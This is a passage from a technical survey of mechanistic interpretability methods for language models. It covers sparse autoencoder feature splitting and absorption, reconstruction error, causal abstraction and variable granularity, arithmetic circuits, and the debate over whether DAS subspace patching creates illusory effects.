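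Ablating the "plural animal" feature has an effect of 1 on a quarter of the sentences and 0 on the rest, so its mean effect is 0.25. The other three features also have mean effects of 0.25. A researcher who keeps only features with a mean effect above 0.3 rejects all four and may conclude that the layer doesn't carry number. But ablating the four together has an effect of 1 on every sentence. If the variable were divided equally among eleven features, as many as there were San Francisco features, each would have a mean effect of only 0.09.

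Unlike the redundant heads in the previous section, these features never carry the value on the same input. Their effects add up exactly, and the mistake comes from averaging. Averaging each feature's effect only over inputs where it fires would give all four a score of 1. But a feature that fired only on the word "keys" could score 1 too, so a researcher also needs to report the share of plural subjects each feature covers.

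Patching can even produce effects that look like errors. If the base is "The dogs" and the source is "The keys", copying the "plural animal" feature from the source sets it to zero and removes the plural signal, although both subjects are plural. If two active plural features have the same effect as one, each feature's interchange intervention accuracy is 58% over pairs in which number and kind vary independently, compared with 50% for a feature with no influence.

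### General features with exceptions

The first careful measurements of these faults used a spelling task. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) prompted Google's Gemma-2-2B with a few worked examples and asked it for the first letters of words. They trained a probe for each letter on the activations at the word, then looked for the SAE feature whose encoder direction was closest to each probe.

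Some letters were split across more than one feature. In one SAE, one feature fired on words beginning with a capital L and another on words beginning with a lower-case l. Chanin and colleagues counted a split whenever adding one more feature to a classifier raised its F1 score (which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1) by more than 0.03. They don't regard such splits as a serious problem, because the separate features are easy to find.

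A less visible fault appeared at layer 3. Feature 6510 seemed to mean "starts with S", with an F1 of 0.81, but it didn't fire on "short", a word the model could spell. Feature 1085, which fires on variants of "short", was active instead. Its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of feature 6510's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it supplied a similar amount of the "starts with S" signal.

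Ablating feature 1085, the "short" feature, lowered the logit of the right letter, relative to the average wrong letter, by more than 6, while no other feature had an effect above 0.5. When Chanin and colleagues removed the probe's direction from feature 1085 before ablating it, the ablation no longer had a significant effect, so the model evidently relied on the S information inside that feature. The researchers call this feature absorption, in which a general feature stops firing when a more specific one carries its direction.

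A small example shows why training rewards it. Let $p$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $c$ the direction for "short", at right angles and of length 1. The activation is $p$ for other S-words and $p + c$ for "short". Now consider two features with

$$\text{encoders: } p - \delta c,\; c \qquad\qquad \text{decoders: } p,\; c + \delta p,$$

where $\delta$ is between 0 and 1. On "short", the first feature's activation is $(p - \delta c)\cdot(p + c) = 1 - \delta$ and the second's is 1. The decoder returns $(1-\delta)p + c + \delta p = p + c$, so the reconstruction is perfect whatever $\delta$ is. But the sum of the activations is $2 - \delta$, and the penalty is lowest at $\delta = 1$, where the general feature is silent on "short". If the decoder directions must have length 1, the single active feature has an activation of about 1.41, which is still better than 2.

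This doesn't prove that the best possible SAE absorbs features, because the comparison covers only one family of solutions. But Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern in SAEs trained on artificial data with this kind of hierarchy. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAEs recovered the directions correctly. When the strength of the general concept varied, the general feature sometimes fired weakly instead of not firing at all.

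They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones. Shi and colleagues put the highest average rates at about 35% of the words the probe classifies correctly. These rates depend on hand-set thresholds and cover only first letters. They are probably underestimates, because the measure counts absorption only when the general feature is completely inactive and one specific feature has by far the largest effect. The measure also stops working after layer 17, by which point attention has moved the letter information to the end of the prompt.

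Grammatical number meets the condition for absorption, since every plural noun implies "plural". A "plural" feature might fire on every plural noun except "people". If "people" makes up a tenth of the plural subjects, ablating the feature has a mean effect of 0.9, which looks like a good match with a little noise. If the test sentences don't include "people", the match looks perfect. The exception also makes the "people" feature misleading, because ablating it changes the verb even though its description mentions only the word.

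Chanin and colleagues saw something similar when they tried to change the model's answer by setting the feature for the true letter to zero and giving the feature for another letter its usual value. With the best SAEs for layers 7 to 9, this edit often worked on average, but it completely changed the answer for some words and had no effect on others. It worked better with dictionaries of about 16,000 features than with those of about 65,000.

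### Whether any dictionary has the right units

If larger dictionaries were simply better approximations to one true list of features, a researcher could increase the dictionary size until the list stopped changing. Leask and colleagues call the units on such a list canonical, meaning unique, complete and atomic (impossible to break down further). They tested completeness and atomicity separately.

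Stitching tests whether a smaller SAE's dictionary is complete by moving features into it from a larger SAE. A feature from the larger SAE counts as novel if its highest cosine similarity with any feature in the smaller one is below 0.7. Of the 1,536 features in one SAE, 657 were novel relative to a 768-feature SAE. One of these was a feature for "make sure", whose closest matches in the smaller SAE had similarities of only about 0.3. Adding novel features usually improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary had been missing something. Adding one of the other features usually made the reconstruction worse, because it duplicated features the smaller SAE already had. Those features had to replace their counterparts instead.

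To test whether the features of a large sparse autoencoder (SAE) were atomic, researchers trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on its 49,152 decoder directions. The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in these directions using 2,304 meta-features, with about four active for each direction. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-features for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of the meta-features, a language model picked the right original feature out of five 73% of the time, though this test was fairly easy because the other four features were random.

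These tests make it hard to treat any one dictionary size as correct. They provide less evidence about GPT-2's own variables, because the meta-SAE decomposed the SAE's weights and no one intervened on the network to test whether it represents Einstein with one variable or six.

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) is more optimistic. It treats features in small SAEs as "molecules" that larger SAEs with suitable sparsity split into true atoms. For example, one feature in a 4,000-feature SAE mixes the Transformers films, electrical transformers and mathematical transforms. Separating these is clearly an improvement, but the theory also allows for families of atoms with no feature that fires for the whole family. If the hypothesised variable is the family, as "plural" might be, a search over the atoms would still reject each one.

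### Variables lost in the reconstruction error

Splitting and absorption at least leave the variable somewhere in the dictionary. An SAE's output is only an approximation, however, and the full activation is

$$h = \hat h + e,$$

where $e$ is the reconstruction error. When researchers ablate SAE features they often add $e$ back, as Chanin and colleagues did, so that inserting the SAE doesn't itself change the model's output. The later layers then still receive any information that the SAE missed, whatever happens to the features.

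Suppose grammatical number accounts for 1% of the variance in $h$ and the SAE misses exactly that 1%. The SAE still explains 99% of the variance, but no patch to its features can change the verb. The table compares this case with the earlier invented ones, using pairs that differ only in number.

| Where the SAE puts the variable | Largest mean effect of patching one feature | Effect of patching all features | Effect of patching the whole activation |
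| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One feature | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Four features, each for a quarter of nouns | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| A general feature, with a tenth of cases absorbed | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| The reconstruction error | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Patching all the features produces $\hat h(s) + e(b)$, and patching the whole activation produces $\hat h(s) + e(s)$. If the second patch works and the first doesn't, the network's output depends on something in the error $e$. One can also treat $e$ as a unit, as Arora and colleagues did when they allowed the error term in their SAE circuits.

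Real SAE errors have structure. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to predict the error $e$ from the activation $h$ with a linear map. Depending on the SAE, the map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance, averaged over coordinates, which suggests that SAEs mostly fail to learn some large linear subspaces. The next layer could easily read a variable in one of those subspaces, and DAS might find it even if a search over features could not. Larger SAEs also had high error on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones.

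Some of the missing information matters for prediction. *ScopeSAE* (2026) reports that adding back the part of the error aligned with the model's prediction lowered the cross-entropy loss by 0.111.

The percentage of variance explained is a poor guide to whether an SAE has found a particular variable. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested four types of SAE on artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, some active far more often than others. Each type explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the directions and the fourth recovered 43%. Most of the recovered directions were frequently active ones. Even when an SAE reconstructs real activations with little error, the features that a researcher has named may cover only a small part of the activation. In *From Correlation to Cause* (2026),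 an SAE explained 99.7% of the variance at the last position of IOI prompts, but the fifteen features identified as carrying name information explained 30.7%.

### Nested dictionaries

One response is to change the training so that general features survive. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, train several dictionaries inside one another, like Russian dolls. The main part of the loss is

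$$L = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \|h - \hat h_{1:m}\|^2,$$

where $\hat h_{1:m}$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ features alone. For Gemma-2-2B the sizes in $\mathcal{M}$ ran from 2,048 to 65,536. If "starts with S" is among the first 2,048 features and "short" comes later, the smallest dictionary has to rebuild "short" without its specific feature. The general feature therefore has a reason to keep firing on that word.

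On the first-letter task, with 40 features active on average, the nested SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary SAE of similar design. It needed an average of one feature per letter, while the ordinary SAE needed three. But its reconstruction was slightly worse (70% of the variance against 72%), and it took about 50% longer to train.

This is good evidence that nesting preserves general features when concepts form a hierarchy, but nesting doesn't ensure that an SAE finds the network's variables. In the test by Korznikov and colleagues, where the directions had no hierarchy, the nested SAE was one of the three that recovered only 7–9% of them. *HiPACE* (2026) notes that the theoretical argument that the first level should learn the general concept needs an extra assumption about the data or the training. The smallest dictionary could also leave out a variable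 such as number, which may account for little of the variance. And since the researcher imposes the hierarchy, finding it in the features doesn't show that the network uses one.

*C²R* (2026) penalizes spreading one concept over redundant features, and *Tree SAE* (2026) learns explicit parent and child features.

### Grouping features

A researcher can instead keep the existing dictionary and intervene on several features at once. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026), ablating nine selected features together cut accuracy on one task from 100% to 18.4%. Ablating random sets of nine, matched for how often and how strongly they fired, left accuracy at 93.6% on average. In a preliminary check in *Many Are My Names* (2026), ablating a single feature rarely changed a behaviour known to be tied to it. The two studies used different tasks, so comparing them doesn't show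 how much grouping adds, but both results fit the four-feature example.

As with attention heads, the separate effects of features may not add up to the effect of the group, so the researcher has to ablate the whole group together to measure its effect. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) tested how well the effects of individual features explain their joint effect. For subject-verb agreement, the individual effects explained the joint effect no better in SAEs with better reconstructions.

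Someone also has to decide which features belong together. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) gives this job to a language model, with detailed instructions. One is never to merge features that promote a concept with features that suppress it, because the effects of ablating both could cancel out. Other rules rely more on judgement, and a large enough group will transfer everything in the layer. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) therefore compares each group with random features from outside every labelled group, using the same number in each layer.

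Grouping works well for ordinary splitting, because the pieces resemble one another, but less well for absorption. A rule that groups features by description or similar direction would probably leave feature 1085 out of a "starts with S" group, since it looks like a feature for "short".

### Choosing features by their effect on the output

Researchers often choose features by when they fire, but this can mislead them about what the features do. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) gives the example of a feature that fires on the word "primary". Strongly amplifying it made the model repeat "school", as if continuing the phrase, rather than write about the concept. The paper proposes an output score, which measures how amplifying a feature on a neutral prompt changes the model's predictions. Features with high output scores steered the text better.

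Rankings based on activations can also conflict with ablation results. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) found that the change implied by a probe and the effect of ablating a single feature had opposite signs in 11–24% of cases. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026), ablating the most active features did no more damage than ablating random ones.

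Selecting features by their effect removes those that only correlate with the variable, and it can pick out an absorbing feature such as 1085 regardless of its description. But amplifying a feature shows what it can make the network do, which may not be how the network uses it on ordinary inputs. Ablating the feature on inputs where it fires is a better test of use. No method of selecting features can find a variable that is only in the reconstruction error.

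## When the hypothesised variable is itself too coarse or too fine

Even with ideal units, a search fails if the network never computes the hypothesised variable. For example, a network might represent plural nouns ("the dogs") separately from joined subjects ("the dog and the cat"), and so have no single variable for plural subjects. The theory of causal abstraction gives the conditions a variable must meet to fit a network.

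### The condition

Let $\tau$ be a rule that translates states of the network into values in the hypothesised causal model. It might translate the vector at "keys" into "plural", for instance. A researcher can then predict the result of an intervention by two routes. The first is to set unit $Z$ to a state $z$, run the network, and translate the result. The second is to translate $z$ first, set the variable $V$ to that value, and run the causal model. Causal abstraction requires both routes to end in the same place:

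$$\tau\big(N_{Z \leftarrow z}(x)\big) = H_{V \leftarrow \tau(z)}\big(\tau(x)\big).$$

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) measures how often this holds at the output.

*Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017) defines an early version of the condition, called an exact transformation. It lets the researcher choose, separately from $\tau$, which intervention on the detailed system corresponds to which intervention on the simple one. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) calls this version arguably too flexible. *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018) offers a stricter version in which $\tau$ determines the pairing.

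The set of allowed interventions matters as much as $\tau$. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) gives an example in which a simple model counts as an exact transformation although it lacks a causal link it should have. It also notes that allowing fewer interventions weakens the connection between the two models. A study that patches from only a few kinds of source input therefore makes a weak claim, even if every patch succeeds.

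One consequence of the condition is that states with the same translation must have the same effects. Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, call this the abstract invariance condition. For every input $x$,

$$\tau(z_1) = \tau(z_2) \;\Rightarrow\; \tau\big(N_{Z \leftarrow z_1}(x)\big) = \tau\big(N_{Z \leftarrow z_2}(x)\big).$$

A variable is too coarse if it breaks this rule, because it then merges states that the rest of the network treats differently.

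A variable is too fine if it distinguishes values that the network merges. Suppose a researcher hypothesises that a unit carries the exact number of keys, but the network records only singular or plural. "Two keys" and "three keys" then leave the unit in the same state, and no $\tau$ can map that state to both 2 and 3. The hypothesis can still score 100% under patching if the output is only "is" or "are", because both counts predict "are".

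### Total cholesterol

Spirtes and Scheines used a medical example of a coarse variable in 2004, and *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* retells it. Researchers once thought that total blood cholesterol was an important factor in heart disease, so they assigned patients to diets that raised or lowered it. Some trials found that higher total cholesterol increased heart disease, and others found the opposite. The current explanation is that the total combines LDL cholesterol, which raises the risk, with HDL cholesterol, which lowers it.

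In a toy version, let

$$\text{risk} = 2\cdot\text{LDL} - \text{HDL}.$$

| Diet | Change in LDL | Change in HDL | Change in total | Change in risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | +20 | 0 | +20 | +40 |
| B | 0 | +20 | +20 | −20 |
| C | +10 | +10 | +20 | +10 |

In this example, raising total cholesterol by 20 has no single effect on risk, and measuring the total more precisely wouldn't help. A diet that raised LDL by 6.7 and HDL by 13.3 would leave risk unchanged, although both kinds of cholesterol affect it.

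Epidemiologists describe this as a treatment with several versions. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) traces the term "treatment variation irrelevance" to the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele, who used it for the assumption that all versions have the same outcome. VanderWeele also analysed mediators with several versions. Total cholesterol is such a mediator in the toy example. It is the same under diets A and B, so the indirect effect through it is zero, but the risks differ by 60. Someone who measured only the total would attribute that whole difference to a route that bypasses cholesterol. Someone studying a network could make the same mistake and look for a second unit when the first already carries the entire effect.

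Xia and Bareinboim propose keeping the coarse variable but treating each of its values as a distribution over finer ones. In their example, two insurance companies sell the same two cheap plans, one of which pays 90% of claims and the other 10%. The coarse variable records both as "cheap plan". The better plan makes up 80% of the first company's cheap plan sales and 20% of the second's. A cheap plan therefore has a 74% chance of paying a claim if it comes from the first company and 26% if it comes from the second. These averages are correct, but they depend on each company's mix of plans and make the company itself appear to affect whether a claim is paid.

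If "plural" covers two versions and the unit carries only one of them, an average score over many patches is ambiguous, since it depends on how often each version occurs among the test sentences. A single patch doesn't have this ambiguity, because it copies one actual state and so only one version.

Yang and colleagues list three remedies from epidemiology that also apply to patching. One can define the variable more narrowly until its versions no longer differ, vary the versions deliberately and check that the effect is stable, or settle for an average over a stated mix of versions. They use the third in a study of prompts. When they swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time. When they only paraphrased one sentence, it did so 14.1% of the time, a statistically indistinguishable rate. Base and source prompts that supposedly differ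 only in $V$ always differ in wording too, so a patching study could use paraphrases as a baseline in the same way.

### Addition as heuristics and as rotation

Two research groups studying addition in language models started from different units and arrived at different variables. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied hidden neurons in four models, including Llama3-8B, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. They patched each neuron between arithmetic prompts and found that about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to get the answers right. Many of these neurons respond to a simple pattern: one responds to subtraction problems with answers between 150 and 180, and others to problems whose first number is even.

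They sorted 91% of the most important neurons into types of this kind. Removing all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy on prompts that fit its pattern by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. Accuracy on other prompts usually fell less. They concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics", each of which slightly raises the score of the right answer, rather than a single algorithm.

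Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for subspaces in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. They modelled the vector for a number $a$ as a weighted combination of nine functions, namely $a$ itself and

$$\cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\quad \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T} \qquad \text{for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100.$$

Each period $T$ gives a circle on which a number's position depends only on its remainder when divided by $T$. Together with the straight line for $a$, the circles form a kind of helix. To test this description, they patched in the vector that the formula predicts instead of the real one. In GPT-J, with each method at its best layer, the predicted vector raised the logit of the right answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real vector and 3.09 for a polynomial with the same number of terms. The vectors at the end of the prompt fitted a helix for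 the sum. They therefore proposed that models add by rotation, as on a clock, combining the angles for $a$ and $b$ to get the angle for $a+b$. They couldn't isolate the step that performs the rotation.

The algorithmic and heuristic accounts are largely compatible, although *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) presents them as opposing views. A heuristic neuron that fires when the sum is one more than a multiple of five can push the representation towards one angle on the circle of period 5. A few such neurons with different preferred angles can together produce any angle on that circle.

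In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found neurons that work like this in Llama-3.1-8B. They used distributed alignment search (DAS) to find a subspace for the sum, then picked out 28 hidden neurons in layer 18 that write strongly to it. The neurons cluster by the period of their firing, and each cluster writes to the circle with the same period. For 18 + 4, the outputs of the period-5 neurons add up to a vector that points at 2, the remainder when 22 is divided by 5. Removing the 28 neurons cut accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while removing all the other neurons in that layer cut it only to 86%.

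The short periods seem to help the model distinguish neighbouring sums. On a circle of period 100, the sums 22 and 23 lie only 3.6° apart, but on a circle of period 2 they lie on opposite sides. When Feucht and colleagues removed only the two neurons with period 2, probability moved from the right answer to neighbouring numbers, which were odd if the answer was even.

So the two accounts mostly describe the same computation at different levels. The heuristics are more useful for predicting the effect of removing a neuron, and the circles for predicting the effect of patching a number. Some disagreement remains. Kantamneni and Tegmark's periodic fits to individual neurons in GPT-J recovered about 75% of the real neurons' performance, and the rest may include heuristics that aren't periodic. The helix also did worse than ordinary principal components on three other tasks, including integer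 division and multiplication by 1.5. Nikankin and colleagues found that about 45% of the important neurons for each of the four arithmetic operations were unique to that operation.

A similar reconciliation applies to small networks trained to do modular addition, which keeps only the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number. Earlier work had described two circuits, the "clock", which adds angles, and the "pizza", which averages the two numbers' positions on a circle. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that both are versions of one procedure. In this procedure, each neuron fires for a set of candidate answers that lie close together on the circle for its frequency, and the right answer is where the sets for several frequencies overlap.

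A description that loose might fit any network, so it needs to predict something new. This one implies that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and experiments confirmed this across architectures and moduli. However, *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that models with similar representations of numbers can differ fundamentally in functional structure, so finding the same circles in two models doesn't show that they add in the same way.

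### A variable that fits only some prompts

Feucht and colleagues mainly studied questions such as "What month is six months after August?" An obvious hypothesis is that the model computes the output month, a variable with twelve values. The results strongly supported this hypothesis by the usual standard, with a DAS subspace for the output month reaching an IIA of about 100% after the MLP in layer 18.

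They then patched from month questions into ordinary addition prompts, using the combined subspaces of the two tasks. If layer 18 held only the month, a patch from "six months after August" could at best yield 2, for February, but the model tended to answer 14, the sum of 6 and 8. Questions with sums of 3 and 15 both have the answer March, but patching from them produced different numbers. In over 60% of cases, the model output the predicted sum or that sum plus 100. The model evidently adds first and converts the sum to a month in later layers.

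The output month is an adequate variable for month questions, unlike total cholesterol, which fails even for its original purpose. Sums of 3 and 15 have the same effect on the model's answers to month questions, so they can be merged. The month becomes too coarse only when the patches include addition prompts. The sum, which is the finer variable, also explains errors that the month can't. On month questions that the model got wrong, such as "twenty months after October", the patch still produced the correct sum 63% of the time, so those mistakes probably arise when the model converts the sum to a month. If the last layers keep only the month, the sum would be too fine a variable there.

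### Relations and formats

Patching can also pick out a finer variable than the one a researcher wants. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025), in *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, looked for relations such as "is the opposite of" in two Llama-3.1 models. Each prompt gave five examples of a relation, written in English, in another language or as multiple-choice questions.

Researchers first chose attention heads by patching. On prompts with scrambled examples, they replaced one head's output with its average over intact prompts and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. The summed outputs of the top heads are called a function vector. If these heads carried only the relation, the vector would be similar for all antonym prompts. The vectors were similar for English and French prompts, but those for multiple-choice prompts clustered together, whether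 the prompts were about antonyms or categories.

For a second selection, they measured how similar each head's outputs were for every pair of prompts, then correlated that similarity with whether the two prompts shared a relation. They summed the outputs of the three best heads into a "concept vector". For prompts with the same relation, these vectors had an average similarity of 0.8 across languages and 0.7 between open-ended and multiple-choice formats. Many heads that scored high on this measure scored low on patching. Patching with all three formats didn't help, since 89% of the top 100 heads stayed the same.

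One explanation is that the patching score depends on a particular next word. Knowing that the relation is antonymy isn't enough to choose between "cold" and the letter "b", so heads that also carry the format score higher. But the test denoised one head at a time, and in the indirect-object circuit such tests missed most of the heads that act early. The concept heads are in early to middle layers, so they might rank higher under noising.

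Opiełka and colleagues also tested whether the models use the concept vectors. They gave the models prompts that mixed antonyms with translations and added the vector, scaled up tenfold, to the residual stream. This made antonyms more likely, and concept vectors from French prompts worked better than function vectors from the same prompts. With no examples in the prompt, however, function vectors produced the right answer about 50% of the time in the smaller model and 58% in the larger one, compared with 14% and 2% for concept vectors. Evidently, the relation alone is seldom enough to produce an answer.

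The search found no such heads for "next" and "previous". The best correlation was 0.16, compared with 0.75 for the verbal relations. Yet the larger model answered 98% of questions about the next or previous item in familiar lists. That model may represent "next weekday" and "next symbol in this string" separately, in which case "next" is too coarse a variable. The method can detect only linear representations, so a shared non-linear one remains possible.

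### Sorting inputs by whether the hypothesis holds

An average IIA can hide where a hypothesis fails, and *Bucketing the Good Apples* finds the inputs on which it holds in four steps.

1. Keep only the inputs that the model answers correctly.
2. Find a candidate unit for the variable, by DAS or whole-state patching.
3. Link two inputs if patching gives the predicted output in both directions, then look for a large group in which at least 98% of pairs are linked.
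4. Train a classifier to predict which new inputs belong to the group.

One test used a copy of GPT-2 small fine-tuned to compute $(o_1 \wedge o_2) \vee o_3$, where each $o$ is true or false, $\wedge$ means "and" and $\vee$ means "or". The starting hypothesis had only one variable, the final answer. DAS found a site for it with an IIA of about 0.78. The inputs then split into two groups, one where $o_1 \wedge o_2$ was always false, so the answer was $o_3$, and one where $o_1 \wedge o_2$ was always true.

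We would expect this pattern if the site carried only $o_3$. Predictions from the hypothesis "this site carries the answer" would then be correct whenever the source's $o_3$ is true or the base and source agree on $o_1 \wedge o_2$. On random inputs, this happens 81% of the time, which is close to the measured score. The failures therefore suggest a missing variable, $o_1 \wedge o_2$. Repeating the procedure on that variable separated $o_1$ from $o_2$.

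In a second test, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct read ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and answered a question about one of them. The hypothesis was that the model tracks the position of the relevant statement. Only 24% of input pairs were linked. The well-explained group consisted mostly of questions about the first three statements and the last. A classifier using position alone picked out new inputs with an IIA of 90%, and one using SAE features reached 98%. The grouping alone doesn't show whether position is too fine a variable for the middle of the list or the model relies on something else there.

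However, a high score within a group supports a hypothesis only if the variable takes different values within that group and those values change the output. In a third test, a subspace trained to carry the language of a city had an IIA of only 14.3% overall, but about 98% within a group of English-speaking cities and within a group of Spanish-speaking ones. Within the English group, base and source always share a language, so the hypothesis predicts no change, and a unit with no influence on the output would also score highly. The same problem arises for the logic inputs with $o_1 \wedge o_2$ true, where the answer is always "true".

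### How much of the choice is subjective

One argument holds that the choice of variable is irreducibly subjective, because causal methods need well-defined variables and can't supply them, so someone has to propose a variable before any of these tests can begin. Variables can be defined in endless ways, so any study tests only a tiny share of the possible hypotheses. Automated searches still depend on researchers' choices. An SAE's features depend on its loss, size and training data, and DAS depends on a hypothesis and on a restriction to linear maps, without which almost any variable can be made to fit. A person also has to look at examples and judge whether a label such as "truthful" suits them. On this view, researchers should publish how they labelled their variables so that others can check the labels on a sample. Nikankin and colleagues partly concede this argument, noting that they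 defined their types of heuristic by patterns that humans can recognise.

The best reply is that proposing a variable and testing it are separate steps. Total cholesterol fails the condition no matter who proposes it. The logic task shows that failed tests can also guide the next proposal, since the search started with only the model's answer and ended with the parts that make up that answer. The search also ruled out $(o_1 \vee o_3) \wedge (o_2 \vee o_3)$, which no test of behaviour alone could have done, because that formula matches the model's answer on every input.

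For a given unit and a given set of prompts and outputs of interest, the coarsest acceptable variable assigns two states of the unit the same value exactly when they have the same effect in every allowed patch. Identifying this variable doesn't require anyone to judge what it means. For month questions alone, it would be the month, but including addition prompts would make it the sum.

Researchers still choose the prompts, the outputs and the kind of map, and *Bucketing the Good Apples* lists its method's dependence on a prior description of the task as a limitation. Researchers also choose the variable's name. If they call it "plural", they should test it on words like "scissors" and "news", whose spelling, meaning and verb form don't all agree in number.

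## When a learned subspace has an effect the whole unit lacks

Patching a learned direction often changes a network's output more than patching the whole activation vector that contains it. Tanyel and Ayvaz point out that distributed alignment search (DAS) typically scores two to three times as high as whole-state patching on the CausalGym benchmark. Some directions have a clear effect even at a site where whole-state patching has none. Such a direction may isolate a variable that the rest of the vector obscures, or the patch may create an effect that the network never produces by itself.

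Some cases are easy to explain. If a test requires a patch to change $V$ without changing $W$, a vector that carries both must fail, while a subspace that carries only $V$ can succeed. The RAVEL benchmark has pairs like these, and whole-state patching fails on them completely. It is more puzzling when a subspace does better on a test that gives credit for any move towards the source's answer, because whole-state patching transfers everything the network computed at the site, including what is in that subspace.

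### Combining two inactive directions

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can happen with a network of three hidden neurons. It takes a number $x$ and computes

$$h = (x,\, 0,\, x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3,$$

so its output equals its input. The output ignores $h_1$, which makes $h_1$ "disconnected". The second neuron, $h_2$, is "dormant": the output would respond if it changed, but no input ever changes it. Only $h_3$ carries $x$ from input to output.

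We patch along the direction $v = (1,1,0)/\sqrt2$, with $x = 1$ as the base and $x = 5$ as the source. The two states differ by $(4,0,4)$, and the component of this difference along $v$ is $(2,2,0)$. Adding it to the base state $(1,0,1)$ gives $(3,2,1)$, so the output is $2\cdot2 + 1 = 5$, which matches the source's output. Patching $h_3$ gives the same result, but patching $h_1$ or $h_2$ alone would not change the output. Patching along $v$ changes it because $h_1$ differs between the inputs and $h_2$ can affect the output.

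Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small on the indirect object identification (IOI) task. The variable was which of the two names comes first. S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 pass this information to the name movers in later layers. The layer 8 MLP sits between them but contributes little to the task. The researchers used DAS to train one direction in that MLP's hidden neurons and another in the residual stream after layer 8, then tested both on new names and sentence templates.

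| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Predictions flipped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All hidden neurons of the MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream vector | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part the name movers ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

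A positive number means the patch weakened the model's preference for the right name, as intended, and a number above 100% means the average preference reversed. The −8% therefore means that patching the whole MLP slightly strengthened that preference.

The MLP has 3,072 hidden neurons but writes to a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden activation have no effect on its output. The learned direction lay partly in these dimensions and lost most of its effect when that part was removed. The residual-stream direction kept most of its effect in the comparable test.

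Makelov and colleagues considered another explanation, that the MLP contains two real signals that cancel. They think this is less likely, because they found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones. They also argue that almost any MLP between two heads that communicate through the residual stream should contain such a direction, and it would be surprising if all these MLPs contained cancelling signals.

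The same mechanism may explain why editing a fact can work even in layers that don't seem to store it. For example, researchers can make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome by adding a rank-one matrix to an MLP's output weights. Makelov and colleagues showed that in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, such edits are nearly equivalent to interventions along a single direction, and that these interventions have almost no effect without their disconnected part. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the layer stored the fact.

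### The case against calling it an illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object first to the test that removes a direction's disconnected part. They apply it to $h_3$, the direction that Makelov and colleagues regard as correct in the three-neuron network. The output depends only on activity along $(0,2,1)$, and the part of $h_3$ along that direction is $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Patching with this shorter vector moves the output from 1 to 1.8, whereas patching with the full $h_3$ moves it to 5. So $h_3$ keeps only 20% of its effect and fails the test.

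This figure assumes that the vector keeps its reduced length of 0.45. Makelov and colleagues' code rescales it to length 1, and the patch then moves the output all the way to 5. According to a footnote in the reply, rescaling would make the loss larger, but the arithmetic shows that it makes the loss smaller. The test doesn't help Makelov and colleagues in this network either, since $v$ also reaches 5 after rescaling. The output depends on only one direction, so the connected part of every vector points the same way. A real MLP writes to hundreds of dimensions, where the test can distinguish between directions.

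A second objection concerns the choice of coordinates. If we use $v$ and $(1,-1,0)/\sqrt2$ as axes in place of $h_1$ and $h_2$, the same network computes

$$y = x - x + x.$$

The first term comes from $v$, the second from the new axis beside it, and the third from $h_3$. The network now appears to copy its input twice and cancel one copy, and causal abstraction gives no reason to prefer either description. Makelov and colleagues concede this for the toy network, but argue that a similar change of coordinates in a transformer would have to mix an MLP's neurons with the residual stream, even though MLPs and attention heads have different functions. The dispute is therefore largely about whether the boundaries between components are meaningful.

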